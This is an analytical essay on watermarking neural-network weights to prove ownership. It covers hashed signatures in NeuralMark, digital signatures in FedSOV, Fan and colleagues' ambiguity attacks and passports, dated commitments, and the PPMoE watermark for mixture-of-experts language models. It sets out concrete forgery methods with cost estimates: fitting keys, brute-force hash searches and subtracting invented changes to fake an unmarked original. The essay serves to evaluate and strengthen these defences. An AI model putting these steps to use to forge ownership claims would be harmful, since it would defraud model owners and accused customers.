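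If Bob could choose which weights carry a 256-bit signature, he could go through the layer in order and, for each bit, take the next weight with the sign he needs. If half the weights are positive, he needs to go through about two per bit, so a layer with a thousand weights is usually more than enough. NeuralMark prevents this by computing the selection from the signature. The verifier must also require the selection to start from a whole layer in its stored order. Otherwise, Bob could start from a subset of the weights chosen so that the selected ones match his signature.

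### How likely is an accidental match?

Yao and colleagues calculate the chance that a new key passes by luck. If each bit of its hash agrees with the network's reading with probability one half, the number of matching bits follows the same distribution as heads in T coin tosses. For a required detection rate ρ, the chance of passing is

2^−T Σ_i (T choose i), with i running from 0 to T − ⌈ρT⌉.

Here i is the number of wrong bits, and ⌈ρT⌉ is the required number of matches, rounded up. With four bits and a pass mark of 75%, a key passes if it has no wrong bits (one way) or one wrong bit (four ways), so the chance of passing is 5/16.

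For T = 256 and the 2025 pass mark of 226 bits, the sum is about 2^−126, slightly more than the 2^−128 the paper states. The March 2026 version, in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, raises the pass mark from 88.28% to 88.29%. This requires 227 bits and lowers the chance to about 2^−129. The change makes Yao and colleagues' bound correct, but it has no practical importance.

A more interesting gap in the proof is that it assumes the verifier's reading of the network is independent of the hash, but in NeuralMark the hash selects the weights that the verifier reads. A small example shows how Bob might exploit this. A layer has the weights 0.3 and −0.2, there is one round of selection, and the signature has two bits. The carrier vector is the average of the selected weights, and Bob's key has the rows (1) and (−1).

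| Hash of the key | Weights selected | Average | Bits read | Matching bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 01 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 01 | 2 |
| 11 | Both | 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
| 00 | None | – | – | – |

Two of the four possible hashes give a perfect match, while the proof allows for only one in four. Bob doesn't control the hash, but he has chosen a key that recovers the selection from the weights. In a real layer, four rounds of selection and averages over many weights probably weaken this connection a great deal. Yao and colleagues don't measure how much of it remains, so their figure is better treated as an estimate than a proven limit.

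The verifier could easily close this gap by generating 512 bits with SHAKE256 instead of 256, then using the first half as the signature and the second half to select the weights. The selection would then carry no information about the signature, and Bob still couldn't choose the signature or the selection. The simpler rule b = H(X), with the carrier vector of the 2017 scheme and no selection, doesn't have this problem.

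### Searching for a key that fits

Bob might try to get around the hash by changing only digits of the key that don't affect the reading. Under the simpler rule, without selection, he first builds a key whose projected values all lie well away from the threshold, then alters the last few binary digits of some entries. Computers commonly store the entries with 24 significant binary digits, and changing the last eight alters an entry by less than one part in 30,000. The projected values barely move, so the key still gives the same string, but its hash is completely different.

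This saves Bob some arithmetic, since he can read the network once and compare many hashes with the result. SHAKE256 also processes its input in blocks, so he can change only the last block and reuse the work on the earlier ones. But he can't choose changes that bring the hash closer to the string he needs. Each altered key is another independent guess, with a chance of about 2^−126 of reaching 226 matches. At a billion guesses per second, he would need about 3 × 10^21 years on average.

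Comparing each hash with several layers would help the forger as little as it would with greedy residuals. The trick with insignificant digits saves him less work under NeuralMark, because every new hash selects different weights and he has to read the network again.

With a short signature, the search becomes practical. Suppose a verifier used 64 bits and kept the pass mark of 88.28%. Bob would need 57 matching bits, so he could have up to seven errors. The number of 64-bit strings with at most seven errors is

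1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 + 7,624,512 + 74,974,368 + 621,216,192 = 704,494,193.

Dividing by 2^64 gives a chance of about 1 in 26 billion. By changing the last eight binary digits of five entries, Bob can produce 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, versions of his key, more than 40 times as many as he needs on average. At a million hashes per second, the search would take about seven hours. If NeuralMark's selection made each attempt take a millisecond, one processor would need about ten months, but a thousand processors would need about seven hours.

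Yao and colleagues use 256-bit signatures for security and embedded 64-bit ones only to see how length affects accuracy. Even a perfect match on 64 bits happens by chance with probability 2^−64, so no pass mark could lower the probability of passing by chance to 2^−128 with such a short signature.

Lowering the pass mark on a long signature has a similar effect. With 256 bits and a pass mark of 70%, Bob needs 180 matches, and the chance per attempt is about 1 in 30 billion. A verifier could go that low to accept damaged marks. When Yao and colleagues retrained only the marked layer and the final classifier from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the detection rate of the genuine 2017 mark in ResNet-18 fell to 70.31%, while NeuralMark's stayed at 100%. With a hashed signature, robustness therefore also helps against forgery, because the verifier can keep a high pass mark when the mark loses few bits.

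The forging experiment on NeuralMark doesn't test any of this. Yao and colleagues checked ten random signatures against marked ResNet-18 networks and found average detection rates of 48.56% on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100. Ten random signatures would score about the same against a 64-bit signature that Bob could forge overnight, or against a scheme that let him choose his own selection of weights. The argument for NeuralMark's resistance to forgery depends on the hash and the calculation of accidental matches. An attack designed for the scheme, such as one that trains a key to read the selection back out of the weights, would test that resistance.

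### Proving possession of a private key

*FedSOV* combines a hashed watermark with a digital signature, a cryptographic tool unrelated to the bit string that this field calls a signature. A signer uses a private key to compute a code for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key.

The scheme is for federated learning, in which several parties train one network together without sharing their data. Each party creates a pair of keys and sends the public key to a server. The server joins the public keys and hashes them, and the parties train the hash into the network as a watermark. The watermark's length doesn't depend on the number of parties. In tests with up to 200 parties, the detection rate stayed above 99%, whereas it fell towards 50% for an older scheme that embeds a separate string for each party.

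To check a claim, the verifier first hashes the list of public keys and compares the result with the bits in the network. The verifier then picks a random message and asks the claimant to sign it. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds and checking about 40.

The matrix used to extract the bits is public and the same for everyone, so Bob cannot fit one of his own. He could search for a public key of his own whose hash matches the network, but this again requires brute force. Or he could try to sign the verifier's message under one of the genuine public keys. *FedSOV* proves that an efficient way of forging these signatures would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

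Its calculation of accidental matches is stricter than NeuralMark's because it assumes Bob can also change the network. Suppose the verifier tolerates 30 errors. Bob can look for a public key whose hash differs from the watermark in up to 60 bits, then alter the network so that 30 of those bits match his hash. The calculation therefore doubles the allowance for errors. It also multiplies the chance of an accidental match by the number of hashes Bob tries and the number of stolen networks he tries them on.

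For 256 bits and 30 tolerated errors, the chance of success is about 2^−58 per attempt, so a search at a billion hashes per second would take about 13 years. A well-equipped attacker could manage that. Longer watermarks solve the problem, and most of the experiments use 1,024 or 2,048 bits. With 2,048 bits, the verifier can accept a detection rate of about 82% and still keep the chance per attempt below 2^−128.

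### Copied keys and second marks

Under the hash rule alone, anyone who obtains Alice's key can use it. She has to show the key to the verifier to prove her claim, and if Bob gets a copy, he can submit the same key and signature and pass both checks. Yao and colleagues assume a fully trusted verifier, which reduces this risk, but keys can also leak in other ways. A leaked key also reveals which weights hold the signature, so Bob could aim an overwriting attack at them.

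NeuralMark optionally lets the owner hash the key together with a text, such as her name, which could help. If the verifier requires this text to identify the claimant, Bob can't pass off Alice's key as his own, because replacing her name with his would change the signature. Yao and colleagues don't use this option in their experiments. In *FedSOV*, copied public keys and old signatures are useless to Bob because the verifier sends a new message each time. He would have to steal the private key, which its holder never needs to show anyone.

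Neither method prevents Bob from embedding his own watermark in the network. He can draw a new key, hash it to get a signature, and train that signature into his stolen copy. The signature then passes every check because it is in the weights. In the overwriting tests above, the attacker's signature had a detection rate of 100% in every run.

But he has changed the weights, so Alice can again show a file that carries only her mark, which the 2019 attack had made impossible. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) also compares the two sides' files, and favours the party who can produce an unmarked original and a copy with only one mark. It considers a thief who computes a false original by subtracting his own mark, as Bob did with the image, and argues that the owner's mark would still be detectable in that false original.

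This argument is weaker for *FedSOV*. Everyone reads the same weights with the same matrix, so the network can return only one string, and a second watermark would replace the first. The paper tests attackers who fine-tune, prune or add noise to the marked weights. Adding enough noise to bring the watermark below the pass mark reduced accuracy by at least 14 percentage points. The paper doesn't test an attacker who trains in a new hash while keeping the network good at its task. That kind of training removed the owner's watermark from greedy residuals, another method that returns a single string, with little effect on accuracy.

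Comparing files also fails for a public network that nobody marked. Bob can download it, keep the download as his "unmarked original", and train his own signature into a second copy. He then has both files that are supposed to identify the owner.

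## From testing whether a watermark survives to testing whether it is unique

Early papers on weight watermarks judged a scheme mainly by whether the owner's mark survived changes to the network. In 2019, Fan and colleagues also asked whether anyone else could produce evidence that passes the same check. They included this question in a formal definition of an ownership scheme and proved a proposition about which schemes fail. The proof has held up less well than the question because it shows only that a counterfeit exists, not that anyone could find it.

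### A definition that includes the forger

Fan and colleagues define a scheme as four processes:

- Embedding (E) trains the network on its task and writes the signature into it.
- The fidelity check (F) measures the network's accuracy M on test data. It passes if M is within a tolerance ε_f of a target accuracy M_t, so that |M − M_t| ≤ ε_f.
- Verification (V) reads the bits with the claimant's key and passes if they are close enough to the claimed signature.
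- Inversion (I) takes a finished network and returns a new key and signature for it.

An inversion succeeds if the new evidence passes V and the network still passes F. A scheme is invertible if at least one successful inversion exists, and non-invertible otherwise. The first three processes cover what the 2017 papers measured. Because of the fourth, anyone who proposes a scheme must also consider how a forger could use the verification rule.

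According to Proposition 1, a scheme is invertible if the outcome of F does not depend on the signature. In the proof, Bob inverts the scheme by freezing the weights and minimising the verification error over the key and the bit string together. The network still passes F because its accuracy hasn't changed.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses the premise about accuracy only in the last step. The second step determines whether Bob passes V. There, the proof assumes that he may choose both the key and the string, and that the smallest error he can reach is small enough.

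A forger who may choose both the key and the signature doesn't need to optimise anything. He can pick a random key and declare the decoder's output to be his signature, which gives an error of zero. This works for any decoder, linear or not. It also works for watermarks that rely on trigger images, since he can pick any images and declare the network's answers to be the secret labels. For schemes that leave claimants this much freedom, the proposition is true but close to trivial. The experiments in the same paper show a harder attack, in which the forger fixes the signature first and then finds a key for it.

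A hashed signature removes that freedom. The network's accuracy still doesn't depend on the signature, so the premise of Proposition 1 holds. But the verifier now requires the string to be the hash of the key, so Bob can no longer carry out the second step as described in the proof.

Taken literally, the proposition still holds even then, because the definition requires only that a counterfeit exist. Suppose each of the 147,456 entries in a key for 256 bits can take just two values. That gives 2^147,456 possible keys. About one in 2^126 would match its own hash in at least 226 bits, so there are roughly 2^147,330 counterfeits. A program that tried one key after another would eventually find one, but no real computer could try enough keys.

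Cryptographers avoid this problem by limiting the attacker's computing time. They call a scheme secure if no efficient program succeeds with more than negligible probability. Li and Chang's proof for image watermarks has this form, and so does the proof in *FedSOV* that nobody can feasibly forge its digital signatures. The 2019 definition sets no such limit. Fan and colleagues say that forging is always possible and takes little computation, but they support the claim about computation with timings for two schemes and a remark that the key has far fewer entries than the network has weights. Neither applies to a hashed key, which is no larger but infeasible to forge.

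The definition also counts any string that differs from the owner's as a new signature. Under greedy residuals, the scheme without a key, Bob can read Alice's string from the network, flip one bit and submit the result, which matches in 255 of 256 places. This is formally a successful inversion, but it's useless to him unless he can show that the altered string is connected to him.

Fan and colleagues' remedy was the passport, a key on which the network's accuracy depends. They state in Proposition 2 that such a scheme is non-invertible if every forged passport pushes the accuracy outside the tolerance, a condition that nearly assumes the conclusion. In 2023, Chen and colleagues used less than 10% of the training data to find substitute passports that kept accuracy within 2% of the original.

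| Scheme | Does accuracy depend on the key? | Verdict of the 2019 propositions | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | No | Invertible | About 147,000 multiplications |
| 256-bit hashed signature | No | Invertible | About 2^126 guesses |
| Passports | Yes | Non-invertible, if forged passports fail | Some training on under 10% of the data |

The propositions put the hardest of the three to forge in the same class as the easiest. The amount of choice the verifier gives a claimant is a better guide to how hard a watermark is to forge.

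### Why survival tests can't expose a counterfeit

A robustness test checks whether the original key and signature still pass after somebody changes the weights, while in a uniqueness test an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for another key and signature that pass. Good results in the first test imply nothing about the second. For example, a scheme whose verifier accepted every claim would be perfectly robust, because the owner's claim would pass after any amount of pruning, but every forged claim would pass too.

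The same decoder checks the genuine and counterfeit pairs against the same weights. Fine-tuning too mild to change Alice's bits usually doesn't change Bob's either, which is why both signatures scored 100% in the 2019 experiments.

With trigger images, the forgeries even did slightly better. To make them, Fan and colleagues added a faint noise pattern to each randomly selected picture and adjusted it until the network gave the picture a label they had assigned at random. This took 100 seconds, about 5% of the time needed to train the network. They then fine-tuned the network on other images and checked which labels it still returned.

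| Network fine-tuned on | Genuine trigger images still recognised | Forged trigger images still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 43.6% | 46.8% |

The difference is only about three percentage points, and Fan and colleagues attribute it to how they optimised the noise. But a verifier who awarded the network to the party with the more durable evidence would have chosen the forger both times.

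Making the watermark more robust doesn't prevent forgery either. Larger margins, repeated readings and error-correcting codes all work as well for Bob's signature as for Alice's. Lowering the pass mark makes any scheme more robust, but it also leaves Bob fewer bits to match. Fan and colleagues cite researchers who made the same point about image watermarking, arguing that "robust watermarks do not necessarily imply the ability to establish ownership".

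At least one earlier scheme for networks had considered a rival claimant. In 2018, Adi and colleagues discussed a thief who fine-tunes a marked network on his own trigger images. According to Fan and colleagues, Adi's defense depended on being able to distinguish the thief's images from the owner's, but the images forged in 2019 were hard to tell from real ones by eye.

Owners still need robustness. A signature that nobody can forge is worthless if an hour of fine-tuning erases it.

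### Evidence that could separate the two claimants

When Alice and Bob each have a key that passes verification on the same file, embedding more signatures doesn't settle the dispute. If Alice embedded ten, Bob can compute ten keys for ten signatures of his own.

A commitment made in advance can distinguish a genuine signature from a forged one. The dated hash that Hong and colleagues propose for language models would also suit a weight watermark. It covers the signature, the secret seed and a random number. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses at the signature and seed against the published hash. In a dispute, the owner reveals all three, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is dated before the disputed deployment.

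That last check is too lenient for a network whose weights are public. Bob can download Alice's network, fit a key and deposit the hash on the day she releases it. If he launches his product six months later, his commitment predates the disputed deployment. The verifier should instead check whether the claimant committed before anyone outside the owner's company could read the weights. Even this rule fails against an employee who had the weights before the release. It also doesn't help an owner who never deposited a hash, in which case Bob's commitment may be the only one on file.

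If Alice makes her commitment before releasing the network, it hardly matters whether she embedded a watermark. She could fit a key to the finished network, as *FreeMark* proposes, and deposit that key. She could also deposit a hash of the weight file, which would prove that she had those exact weights on that date. A watermark becomes useful when the thief has modified his copy, because the hash of a fine-tuned file no longer matches. Alice could then reveal her original file so that the verifier can compare the two sets of weights, but she would have to hand over the whole model.

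The verifier could also check training records. Bob has the finished weights but not the intermediate versions from training. If Alice saved some of these, the verifier can restart training from one and see whether the result is close to the next. A written log is much weaker evidence because anyone can write one. Bob might try to construct a false sequence of intermediate versions by working backwards from the finished weights, so the verifier should repeat some of the training rather than just inspect the files. Repeating training takes far more computation than the single matrix multiplication needed to read a watermark.

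If Alice uses the same key and signature in every network she trains, her key will read the signature in all of them. A key that Bob fitted to only one network should get about half the bits wrong on the others. He can avoid this by also fitting his key to any of her other networks that he can download. Each additional network adds one linear equation for each row of his key, and a row has 576 numbers with which to satisfy them, so a single key could cover hundreds of published networks.

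A network that Alice never released would expose Bob's forgery, but the verifier would have to be sure that she hadn't trained it after the dispute began. Bob can train a private network of his own and embed his signature in it, so this evidence also depends on reliable dates.

### Objections to the definition and the attack

The NeurIPS reviewers of Fan and colleagues' paper questioned the fidelity check more than the attack. One asked whether the test data are fixed in advance and whether the attacker knows them, and called it "very ad hoc" to set the tolerance ε_f after seeing how the networks performed.

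The extended version of the paper confirms that Fan and colleagues did this, using their experiments to choose tolerances of 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the best passports they could reverse-engineer gave accuracies of 84% and 70%, against about 91% and 95% with the genuine ones. Each tolerance is therefore a few points smaller than the corresponding gap, which is about 7 percentage points for AlexNet and 25 for ResNet-18. A tolerance of 20 points would also accept a forged ResNet-18 passport that gives 75% accuracy. The passports of 2023 came within 2%, so any tolerance small enough to reject them would also have risked rejecting genuine networks after ordinary fine-tuning.

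This reviewer also asked for a stronger attack that freezes the weights and moves the passport as far as possible from the genuine one while limiting the loss of accuracy. The extended version reports such an attack in almost the same words. Changing 10% of the signs that encode the signature reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 5%, and changing half of them reduced it by about 50%. The reviewer also wanted a way to show resistance without restricting what the adversary can do. More experiments of this kind couldn't provide one, because each tests only an attack that somebody has thought of.

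The reviewer who pointed out that an informed forger could learn a passport that passes verification added that forging is hard without knowing how verification works, but that this is equally true of any other watermarking method. The reviewer also doubted that people would accept the extra complexity in practice. According to the meta-review of Fan and colleagues' paper, there was a long discussion of the ambiguity attacks, and the rebuttal dealt with most of the concerns.

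*FedSOV* reports the objection that many watermarking schemes don't meet the conditions the forging attack requires. It attributes this to Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking*. That paper is mainly about a removal attack called AdvNP, which alters the lighting in images before the network processes them, so that trigger images stop producing the expected answers. *FedSOV* also describes AdvNP as a removal attack a few lines later. It gives the objection a single sentence, doesn't say which schemes or conditions it means, and then defends against the forging attack anyway. Its corresponding author, Lixin Fan, was the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced the attack, so at least one of the attack's inventors has acknowledged the objection.

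The objection is partly right. Fan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none of the existing methods could deal with their attack, but they had tested only two. Greedy residuals has no key for a forger to fit, and a scheme with registered keys can reject a forged key because of its date. But the 2017 scheme, its voting variant and DeepSigns all meet the conditions. We can sort the schemes this way without an experiment, because the verification rule defines what a claimant may choose.

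### What recent papers test

Two years after the attack, *SoK* (2021) compared watermarks for image classifiers under the same large set of removal attacks. None of the schemes it surveyed was robust in practice. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations did. It recommended testing against more removal attacks and a more realistic adversary. This would give better evidence of whether a watermark survives, but would not show whether it can be forged.

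In 2024, Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that most schemes still prioritised robustness against dishonest suspects. They focused instead on dishonest accusers, who make false claims against models that nobody stole.

Papers that report resistance to ambiguity attacks don't always mean resistance to forgery. Some, such as *DeepTracer* (2025), use the term for an attacker who trains a second mark into the network. *FedSOV* uses it in both senses. Its survey of earlier work describes an attacker who modifies the model, while its theorem about forging concerns one who leaves the parameters unchanged. A scheme can pass a test against second marks and still accept a key that someone computed in under a minute, so readers have to check whether the attacker in the experiment changed the weights.

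Yao and colleagues tested forgery in 2025, but they used only random guesses against their own scheme. A more informative test would give the attacker the weights, the verification rule and every choice the rule allows a claimant.

Hong and colleagues, writing in September 2026, treat ambiguity as a property of the verification rule and make registration part of their protocol. Their experiments, however, test only survival. They compare their fingerprint with five others on three language models, under 13 modifications that include fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models. Omitting a forging experiment is reasonable for their own scheme, because registration makes its security depend on the hash function and the timestamp. But they also don't test which of the other five a claimant could forge. At least one of those, iSeal, also relies on registration, in which an authority derives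 the owner's secret encoder from a key and assigns the questions.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, November 2026) includes forgery in its threat model but doesn't test it. The paper presents PPMoE, a watermark meant to let a vendor identify which customer leaked a copy of a language model. It is designed for models in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The vendor trains a bank of small changes to the weights, 64 in the standard setting, and adds a different combination of 16 to each customer's copy. Each change makes the router choose a particular expert when a prompt begins with a secret trigger.

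The vendor can read the mark by running the triggers, or by subtracting the unmarked model's weights from the suspect copy's and calculating which changes from the bank make up the difference.

The threat model allows an adversary to remove and forge watermarks. Liu, Shin and Wang attacked the mark by adding noise to the router, deleting experts, reducing numerical precision, fine-tuning the model, trying to unlearn the mark, and averaging several customers' copies. After ordinary fine-tuning, the vendor could still read at least 98% of the mark. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers reduced the trigger reading to between 69% and 77%, but the weight comparison still recovered the whole mark. With 10,000 customers in the standard setting, the vendor could identify every member of a group of five who averaged their copies. Liu, Shin and Wang also checked that unmarked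 models don't pass by accident, but none of these tests involves a rival claimant.

The weight comparison appears open to the forgery that Craver and colleagues described for images in 1997. If the verifier lets each claimant supply the unmarked model and the bank, Bob can invent a bank of small random changes, subtract 16 of them from the leaked model and present the result as his unmarked original. If three of the leaked weights are (0.52, −0.31, 0.18) and his changes to them add up to (0.01, 0.02, −0.01), his false original has (0.51, −0.33, 0.19). The difference between the two models is exactly the sum of his 16 changes, so the calculation finds all of them and nothing else from his bank. He doesn't have to train a model, and if the changes are small enough, his false original should work about as well as the leaked model.

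The vendor keeps the real unmarked model and the triggers secret, but this doesn't stop Bob, who uses neither. If the vendor deposited a dated hash of the unmarked model and the bank before the first sale, the verifier could reject Bob's versions.

A customer accused of a leak also has reason to ask who else could have produced the evidence. The vendor can assemble any customer's copy from the bank within seconds. A leaked file with that customer's code therefore came from either the customer or the vendor, and the verifier can't tell which from the watermark.
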